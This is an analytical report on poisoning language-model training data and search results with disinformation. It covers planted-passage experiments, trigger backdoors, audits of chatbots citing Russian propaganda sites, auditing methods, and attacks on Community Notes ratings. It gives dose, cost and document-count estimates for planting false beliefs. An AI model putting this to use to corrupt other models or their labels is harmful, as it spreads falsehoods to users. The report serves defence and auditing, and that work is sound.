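Disinformation usually has to work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested whether it can by training five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with planted passages that favoured one company over a rival (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 passages, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to two versions of a sentence, for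 example one praising Citroen and the same sentence with the company names swapped.

Models trained on clean data preferred the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. At the highest dose, the rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's rate, for example, rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. A hundredth of that dose still raised it by 11 points.

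Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. After the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19. The planted passages in these runs were formatted as chats. When the researchers left out the chat labels, so that the passages looked more like ordinary comments, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below its clean counterpart. With only three comparisons, differences this small could easily be noise.

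This is fairly reassuring about the assistants people use, since developers fine-tune all of them, but less so about moderation tools. To turn the same base model into a classifier, a developer fine-tunes it on labeled posts instead of conversations, which the experiment did not test.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found more persistent effects. The team trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. Three of the four attacks used a trigger. The fourth planted answers to 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. The factual answers were all false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The team then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, but the models still favoured the planted answers on questions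 they had not seen in training. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

Model size doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less after fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues, who used larger models, saw no clear pattern by size for planted beliefs. The two studies also used different planted text and fine-tuning data. Zhang's team wrote 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons and used the chat formats of five well-known models, so their planted text was more varied and looked more like users' later conversations. Without an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, it is hard to say which result a commercial developer should expect.

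According to the 2024 paper's abstract, an attack can also persist at a dose of 0.001%. That attack made models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger, and the team did not test false comparisons below 0.1%. In a large corpus, 0.1% is a lot of text. Fernpost's invented corpus has a trillion tokens, so 0.1% would be a billion tokens, or about 20 million comments of 50 tokens each. If each comment had a 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post about 500 million to get that many into the corpus.

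Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data is nevertheless practical. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before its contents are copied for reuse. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models, so the attack would reach just under 0.3% of that data. This share depends heavily on the corpus. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, so the same attack would reach only about 0.004% of them.

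### Medical misinformation at a smaller dose

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alexander Alber and colleagues tested false medical claims at a hundredth of that dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The researchers generated the million tokens, in 2,000 articles, for five dollars.

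TechSpot reports the result differently, saying that over 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. That figure means little without a clean model's error rate to compare it with, because language models get some medical questions wrong anyway. TechSpot also says that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the planted articles had not targeted, so testing only the targeted subject could miss some of the damage.

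According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), a poisoned model is not easy to discover, and *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* calls for validation that goes beyond conventional benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions covering a whole field. Few of the questions are likely to touch the planted claim, so a model can do badly on those without much change in its score. Hu and colleagues also found almost no difference in general ability between poisoned and clean models (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), although this is less surprising because their attack used a trigger.

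The medical researchers propose screening a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as those between drugs and diseases. If an answer claims that a drug treats a disease, software can flag it when the graph doesn't contain that relation. This suits medicine because such databases already exist. No comparable database records recent political events, such as what a minister said last week, so the method would give much less protection to an assistant that answers questions about current politics.

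### A number of documents or a share of the topic

TechSpot also quotes the medical researchers' estimate that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. The estimate keeps the share of planted text at 0.001%. If the effect depends on that share, larger corpora offer some protection because an attacker has to plant more articles, but if it depends on the number of documents, the original 2,000 articles might be enough.

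The training runs with rival companies help to separate the two, because the larger models trained on more text. At about 40 tokens per parameter, the 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens and the 709-million-parameter one on about 28 billion. The same share is therefore 11 times as much planted text in the larger model. Here are the results of Graf and colleagues for these two models before fine-tuning, in order of the approximate number of planted tokens:

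| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 points |

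Similar numbers of planted tokens produced similar shifts, even where their shares of the training data differed tenfold. At the same share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far. This suggests that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share, even without a trigger. However, larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The web also contains little about whether Boeing or Airbus has better after-sales support, so little text contradicted the planted passages.

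Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the share of planted text alone is a poor guide to its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to teach models to answer in German when the user is called Michael. With 1,500 such examples, Qwen3-8B reached a success rate of 42% to 62% however much clean data they added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect. With no clean data, even 100,000 examples gave a rate of at most 4%, presumably because nothing taught the model when not to answer in German. However, a name is still a kind of trigger, and the clean examples didn't contradict the planted behavior.

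The results differ when the training data also contains the true answer. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka continued the pretraining of models of up to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 subjects, such as whether the cheetah or the tiger is the fastest animal. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

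When the statements were split evenly between true and false, the models still gave false answers less than half the time. It probably helped that they had already learned most of these facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also reports that models trained on contradictory answers tend toward the correct one. But a campaign that repeats one consistent story may be more effective than the scattered errors of ordinary web pages.

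*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) shows an effect of relative frequency using fictional people, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them. The researchers kept the number of sentences about each person fixed and varied how often the text linked the person to a particular institution. When a question named an institution, the model tended to favour the person it had seen more often with that institution.

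Both experiments kept the total amount of text fixed, so adding false statements meant removing true ones, and the number and share of false statements rose together. Neither experiment therefore quite proves that the share matters rather than the number. Testing this would require planting a fixed number of false documents on a topic and varying only the number of true ones.

Other researchers have measured how many documents it takes to make a model adopt a specific falsehood, and the numbers are mostly well above 250. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than any in the pretraining experiments, on between 500 and 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim. The model typically began to answer in line with the claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. More documents helped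 it adopt claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Citing well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

A smaller model showed some effect with fewer documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model adopted 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500.

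In both cases the false documents came at the end of training, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment, so the same number scattered through pretraining would probably change a model less. The two teams also measured belief differently, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve.

The most plausible reading is that the number of planted texts and their share both matter, at different points. A claim has to appear a certain number of times in the training data for a model to learn it, and this number doesn't seem to grow much with the size of the corpus. Whether the model then repeats the claim depends on how much other text contradicts it. Almost no text contradicts a trigger or a comparison that few people discuss, so only the number appears to matter in those cases. The share should matter more when the claim concerns a well-documented fact.

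The share of corrupted text also affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with various proportions of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. This loss of quality followed a power law, roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each case. They used larger shares than attackers typically would, because they were measuring overall damage. A developer who monitors only general quality is therefore unlikely to notice a few thousand planted documents about one topic.

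### Rare topics and small languages

If contradiction by honest pages limits the effect of a planted claim, the most exposed topics are those with few such pages, such as an event in last week's news or a local official whom only two newspapers cover. The share of planted text in the whole corpus is a poor measure of this exposure, as the CulturaX documents about Communist Party plenums showed.

Churina and colleagues found some evidence against this view, since concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones. But they trained the models on the same mixture of true and false statements for each subject, so rare facts did not have fewer true statements to support them. The result suggests that knowing a fact well beforehand protects a model less than one might expect, but it doesn't show what happens when accurate pages are missing.

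Graf and colleagues expect the same problem in languages with little text on the web, because an attacker can saturate it more easily. All their training runs were in English, so they have not tested this, but translation is cheap and the Pravda network already publishes in 47 languages. A thousand planted articles would be a small share of the English pages on the war in Ukraine, but could outnumber the independent reports in a language that has only a few hundred. Developers who repeat scarce text during training to give a small language more weight would also repeat the planted articles.

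Suppose a campaign gets 100,000 comments about a referendum onto pages that Fernpost later crawls. At the rate found in the comment study, about 4,000 of them would reach Fernpost's corpus. At 50 tokens each, they would make up 200,000 of its trillion tokens, or 0.00002%. That is a fiftieth of the share in the medical study, but 4,000 comments is also 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger.

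If Fernpost's corpus has 36,000 other pages about the referendum, the planted comments appear on one in ten of its referendum pages. If the campaign instead targets a regional vote in a small language, with the same odds but only 400 other pages, they appear on about nine in ten of the pages about that vote. The planted pages make up the same share of the whole corpus in both cases. Fernpost's team would see the difference only by counting all pages, including honest ones, on each sensitive topic in each language.

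## Telling contaminated training from contaminated search results

Suppose Fernpost's assistant falsely tells a user that the government has cancelled a referendum. The user can't tell from the answer where the claim came from. The model may have learned it in training, in which case it is stored in the model's weights. Or the search system may have fetched a page that makes the claim, and the model would have answered correctly without that page.

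Blocking a bad page's domain takes effect with the next answer but doesn't change what the model has already learned. Deleting the text from the corpus helps only the next model, and changing the current one takes further training. A team that gets the diagnosis wrong could spend months cleaning a corpus while its assistant keeps fetching the same page. The team also needs the diagnosis to know which tools to check, because a false page misleads only Fernpost's assistant, while a falsehood in the weights can also affect the classifier built on the same model.

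The best-known audits of chatbots and Russian propaganda mostly tested products that search the web, so their figures mix the two problems together.

### NewsGuard's audit

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). They tested 15 false narratives, according to the full report, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces. They gave each chatbot every narrative in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

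The choice of prompts matters a great deal here. A chatbot that obeyed every malicious request and answered all the other questions correctly would also score 33%. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three forms, so nobody outside can tell how much of the total came from malicious requests. They can't be the whole explanation, because six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", a question that an ordinary user might ask after seeing the story elsewhere. (Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine.)

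The report describes the network as both infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve and saturating their training data, but its evidence is mainly about retrieval. Eight of the chatbots cite sources, and seven of those linked to Pravda articles, in a total of 56 answers. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore had no Pravda link, and the true number is higher because some of the 56 debunked the claim. Some of the false answers without a link presumably came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. The others could have come from the model's weights, from other websites, or from the chatbot accepting the question's false premise.

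NewsGuard's follow-up, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that the chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so the comparable March figure is 52%, not 33%. If the questions were equally hard, this is a large improvement in about three months. Companies can change search rankings and safeguards that quickly, but they also replace models often, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the March failures.

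### The data-void explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the same concern and found much lower rates. ("Grooming" is the popular name for flooding the web with text in the hope that AI systems will absorb it.) On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 answers (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%).

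Of the 34 citations, 14 came in answer to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the obscure stories, and none to the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile flyingpenguin blog post about a later study, adds that NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it wrote its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question.

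NewsGuard's published method uses three forms of prompt meant to reflect how people actually use chatbots, and people who have been deceived do ask questions with false premises. NewsGuard scores an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation, and as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful. Many people would consider the second rule harsh. Without the answers, outsiders can't check how often that rule decided the score.

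The lower rates have weaknesses too. Thirteen prompts are few, even when repeated, and the group that produced no Pravda citations had only three. Averaging also obscures large differences between products. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in roughly three of every ten answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but hardly any of the Pravda citations. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The other 17 false answers had some other origin, and a data void on the live web may not explain all of them.

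The argument against grooming seems too strong as well. A successful campaign to plant stories would also show up mainly where few honest pages compete with them. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but reply that Pravda copies everything, whether or not Western media cover the subject. This is a reasonable point about the network's intentions, but for a team running an assistant, a false page that fills a void does the same damage whether or not its publisher was aiming at AI. And because the chatbots could search, the low rates are weak evidence of what the models had learned in training.

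### Later tests

Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited Pravda in two of 30 queries when the German broadcaster NDR tested them in 2026. That is about 7%, close to the 8% from Manchester and Bern. But with so few queries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, a range that also includes the 12% of answers that NewsGuard found linked to the network.

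A much larger study suggests that the attention to Pravda may be misplaced. In *LLM grooming, measured*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The whole study also covered Sweden's election, and according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, only 44 of its 4,531 citations of such sources were to the Pravda network. Blocking every Pravda domain would therefore have removed about 1% of these citations. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often.

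An answer about Russia's position should cite the Russian foreign ministry, and it can do so without repeating a falsehood. But readers often weren't told the source. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the text.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine), published by the British think tank Demos in July 2026, examined how AI models handle the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that makes things up. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group, founded it, and the US and the EU have both sanctioned it. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is the practice of getting content into AI answers. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models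 about them in English, German and French. They collected 3,000 answers, four for each combination of narrative, language and model.

In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited a foundation article as evidence that processed human meat had gone to Ukrainian army warehouses. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Adding the 16.6% and the 30.9% could overstate the rate of false answers, because an answer that omits the sanctions may contain nothing false.

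Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, attributes the results to manipulation of what models retrieve rather than their training data. Part of the evidence is that 98% of the pages the researchers audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The flyingpenguin post objects that a common WordPress plugin does this by default, and that Demos's own page about the report has the same setting. That is good reason to doubt that the setting shows intent. The post also points out that the test can't show whether a model retrieved a claim or learned it in training. Retrieval is the more likely explanation for answers with citations, but to confirm it the researchers would have needed to ask the same questions with search off.

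OpenAI replied that the study used a retired model available only to developers, not through ChatGPT, and Mistral distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. A raw model and a consumer product may use different search tools and instructions, so an auditor has to test the product itself to explain its answers.

### AI fact-checkers that search for evidence

A chatbot asked whether a report is true does much the same job as an AI fact-checker, and contaminated evidence can mislead it in the same way. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, tested this with claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

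A fact-checker has to state the claim it is checking, so repeating a claim isn't always an error. How a model treats the claim matters more. Of Claude's answers that repeated a claim, 60% flagged or contradicted it and 28% presented it as true. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that GDI says Russia had not captured. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question fell into four groups, ranging from no evidence of a capture to a plain statement that the village had fallen. A platform that asked such a fact-checker only once would get a verdict that depended partly on chance.

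GDI also ran a small experiment in which it asked Claude the same questions with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without it, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 without the list and 13 with it), so a team that counted only bad sources could have overestimated the improvement. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect on the answers.

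This could be because the same story appeared on sites outside the blocklist. NewsGuard had warned in its 2025 report that blocking Pravda would leave the Russian outlets it copies from accessible, and that the network keeps adding domains. The wording of the question could also have led the model to agree. GDI's result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show why a blocklist should be tested by checking the model's answers as well as its links.

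Copies particularly mislead a fact-checker that weighs evidence by counting pages. Demos found 437 different links to the foundation's material across a set of sites that reinforced one another, so one source looked like many. Suppose, in the Fernpost example, that a fact-checker reads five pages about a claim. Four are copies of one state news dispatch and the fifth is an independent denial. Counting pages gives four to one in favour of the claim, although there is only one original source on each side. Even a careful system may then return "disputed" for a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues saw this in some chatbots, which listed Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". If Fernpost used such verdicts to label posts for its classifier, the contamination would spread from the search results to the training data.

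### Tracing a false answer

An auditor can usually narrow down the origin of a false answer by changing one thing at a time. The auditor should first ask the question with search off, preferably through a developer interface, where they can be sure it is off. The question should be neutral, and the auditor should ask it in several wordings, several times each, because answers vary. In the Manchester and Bern test, two instances of Gemini given the same prompts differed about 17% of the time in whether they supported the false claim.

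A model that repeats the falsehood with search off may have learned it in training, or it may be guessing or agreeing with the question. Alyukov and colleagues doubted that hallucination explained their results, partly because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods. But the prompts were derived from those falsehoods, so each chatbot could have independently agreed with the prompt. As a control, auditors can invent similar claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts these just as often, the test gives no reason to think it learned the original falsehood. A correct answer doesn't rule out contaminated training either, since fine-tuning may suppress a falsehood under one wording but not another.

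The auditor then asks the same questions with search on. A falsehood that appears only with search on probably came from a fetched page. One that appears in both runs could come from the weights or a fetched page. One that disappears with search on may still be in the weights but corrected by better pages.

Citations help to find the page, but a log of everything the system fetched is better. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. A citation also doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot said there was no definitive evidence that Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Greece, but still listed three Pravda articles claiming that he had. To test a page's influence, the auditor should remove it and every known copy, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

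Asking in several languages can expose a problem that English questions miss, as the Latvian results show, but a difference between languages could come from search results or training data. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute theirs mainly to retrieval, partly because exposure did not rise before the election, while Waight and colleagues traced a similar-looking difference to training data. Repeating the comparison with search off helps to separate the two. The wording has to be equally neutral in every language. In the Latvian study, 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% for a question about minority-language rights.

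Finally, the auditor can ask a model trained before the claim existed. That model can't have learned the claim in training, so any agreement with search off must come from guessing or from the wording of the question. If the auditor gives it the fetched pages and it then repeats the claim, the pages are enough to cause the error. This test works best for new, specific stories, because many campaigns recycle old ones, such as the Ukrainian biolabs story, and an older model may have learned an earlier version. The older model may also be worse at judging evidence, so a difference between the two models isn't always due to the training data.

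Suppose Fernpost's team does all this for two false claims about the referendum, A and B, with 20 wordings and ten repeats of each. The invented results are the share of 200 answers that repeat the claim:

| Test | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, search off | 6% | 34% |
| Current model, search off, claims invented as a control | 5% | 5% |
| Older model, search off | 5% | 6% |
| Current model, search on | 41% | 12% |
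| Current model, search on, pages making the claim removed | 8% | 11% |

Claim A comes from the search results. With search off, the model repeats it about as often as a claim nobody has published, and with search on, it almost never repeats the claim once the pages containing it are removed from the results. Claim B is probably in the weights, because the current model repeats it far more often than the older one does. Turning search on corrects most of those answers by bringing in accurate pages.

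An audit with search on would have ranked claim A as more serious. Fernpost can deal with A the same afternoon by blocking the pages. Claim B could do more harm in the classifier, which has the same weights but no search results to correct it. The team should therefore check how many posts making claim B the classifier has let through.

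## Protecting labels, reports and ratings from manipulation

Labels on training examples can also teach Fernpost's classifier a falsehood that the base model never contained. Nine in ten of those labels come from user reports or from ratings of users' notes, so anyone with enough accounts can influence what the classifier learns without adding text to the pretraining corpus.

### How false labels change a classifier

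The classifier's estimate of the probability that a post is false roughly follows the share of closely similar training posts labelled "false claim". Suppose the threshold for flagging is 60% and the training data contains 100 posts about a rumour that the referendum has been cancelled. Ninety are labelled "false claim", and the other ten might quote the rumour to deny it. A new post repeating the rumour scores about 90%, so the classifier flags it. If a campaign changes 40 of the 90 labels to "acceptable", the score falls to about 50% and the classifier no longer flags the post.

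If 100 posts link to an accurate newspaper report and organised users get 70 of them labelled "false claim", a classifier trained on those labels will flag the next post that links to the report.

Users see a sudden change in either direction. In the first example, 30 changed labels would leave the score at 60%, and the classifier would still flag the rumour. The 31st would take the score below the threshold. Real classifiers respond less predictably, but a team that tracks scores as well as flags is more likely to notice the drift early. A test before release can catch a large shift, but by then the false labels are already in the training data.

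### Campaigns against Google's filters

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that Gmail's filter would learn to let such emails through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much any of them affected the filter, so the case is good evidence that attackers try this, but it doesn't show how well it works.

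He calls the opposite tactic feedback weaponisation, in which people use reports or ratings to get legitimate content treated as abusive. In 2017, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the public score of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. The attack wasn't aimed at a trained model, but the ratings would have become false labels if either store had used them to train a classifier.

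An earlier 4chan campaign manipulated the text of comments rather than their labels. In September 2016, after Google's offshoot Jigsaw announced software to detect abusive comments, users began replacing racial slurs with the names of companies and products, such as Google and Skype. They hoped that the software would either miss the abuse or start flagging innocent mentions of the companies. A reviewer who correctly marked such a comment as abusive would have given the software an example of abuse containing the word "Google". There seems to be no published measurement of whether the campaign changed the tool. Ordinary sentences about Google are so common that it would probably have taken an enormous number of abusive ones to outweigh them, but it would take fewer for a small company or a local politician, whose name appears less often.

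### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

A platform that counts votes is easy to manipulate, because the side with more accounts wins. Community Notes is harder to manipulate because it requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method, which Meta also uses. (Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X.) A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm models each one as

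predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The term *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm calculates from past ratings and which usually corresponds to political leaning, and *f*ₙ is the note's slant on the same scale. The term *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X displays the note only if *i*ₙ exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

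For example, suppose ten equally generous raters judge a note. Nine have a viewpoint of +0.5 and rate it helpful, and one has a viewpoint of −0.5 and rates it unhelpful. In a simple vote the note would win by nine to one. The algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings, from 0 on one side to 1 on the other, and reads off its height in the middle, which is 0.5. With *μ* at about 0.17, the note's score is 0.33, and X doesn't display it. If the tenth rater had also found the note helpful, the score would have been 0.83. (The real algorithm pulls scores towards zero, especially when there are few ratings, so both figures would be lower.)

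In January 2025, only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes on X had helpful status. The example also shows a vulnerability in the method, since the verdict depended entirely on the one rater from the other side.

### How few raters can change it

Selvam and colleagues used X's published code and ratings to simulate accounts whose voting histories made them look like people with opposing views. They could raise up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness over the threshold by adding fewer than ten ratings. That figure assumes accounts at every viewpoint found on the platform. It was 7.0% with only the range of viewpoints that their simulated accounts reached.

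Most of these notes were already fairly close to the threshold. In the lowest quarter, fewer than ten ratings were enough for at most 1.0% of notes, and for none of those that the algorithm had scored as clearly unhelpful. The researchers tested only the core of the algorithm and assumed that nobody else would rate the note in the meantime. In practice, a note attracts more ratings once X displays it, and these may take it down again.

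X also looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. As part of this work, X began asking some contributors to rate particular notes. It calculates a second score from those ratings alone and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30 without these defences, and that asking a random 1% of contributors would multiply the cost by a hundred. The hundredfold increase comes from their cost model, not from a test on the platform.

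Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied the opposite aim, keeping helpful notes off the platform. They ran X's code on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. When about 20% of the raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, the algorithm published none of those notes, and other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their own leanings, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the helpful notes they targeted.

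These percentages may be less alarming than they sound, because X had about 1.15 million raters in the data the team used, and 5% of them is about 58,000 accounts. But an attacker could target individual notes, which have far fewer raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the human-written notes in early 2026 had 23 raters or fewer. Five accounts would be about a fifth of the raters on a note with 23. The simulation spread its bad raters across all notes, so it doesn't show whether a small group concentrating on a few notes would be as effective.

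A case from the 2024 British election suggests that a few coordinated accounts might be able to get corrective notes removed from posts. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found five accounts working together to remove notes from posts by Conservative politicians, including Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. The accounts marked down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were defending and wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Across 84 posts, an unusually high share of displayed notes disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and it says that some of their arguments were right.

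Notes also disappear without any such group. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once X displays a note, it receives many more ratings, mostly favorable from people who share its author's views and mostly unfavorable from others. Notes on political posts are especially likely to disappear, so the fair comparison for the five accounts is with other political posts during an election. Chuai and colleagues can't distinguish coordinated hostile ratings from those of people who simply disliked the note.

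Both kinds of rating cause problems for a team that trains on the verdicts. If Fernpost labelled every note that disappeared as "unhelpful", it would teach its classifier to reject some accurate corrections. It should at least wait until a verdict settles (X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks) and keep a separate category for notes that won agreement and then lost it.

### AI systems that learn from the ratings

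In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed letting AI systems write notes and learn from the ratings, an approach now in use on a large scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which X's own team runs. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status.

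Ratings affect the Community Writer at several stages. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Another customised model predicts how raters will receive each draft and rejects those likely to be rated poorly. A further check compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. After publication, a simpler statistical model examines new ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

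X also uses the verdicts to decide how many notes an AI writer may publish. A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total, leaving out notes that too few people have rated. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500. Organised raters could therefore reduce a writer's output on every subject by voting down its notes on a single subject.

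If manipulated ratings reached the training data, the AI writer might learn to avoid a subject or to prefer one side's version of events, and it would keep doing so until X retrained it. False verdicts in the list of recent failures would have a shorter effect, because newer notes soon replace them. These are inferences from the design. Miller and colleagues report no test with manipulated ratings, and there is no documented case of a campaign on Community Notes contaminating an AI writer.

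The closest experimental evidence comes from chatbots. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, could plant new factual claims in a model trained on user feedback, including plausible but false financial news. The falsehoods then affected the model for everyone. Feedback can therefore teach a model false facts as well as a preferred style. Community Notes should be considerably harder to manipulate this way because it requires agreement across viewpoints, which the experiment did not.

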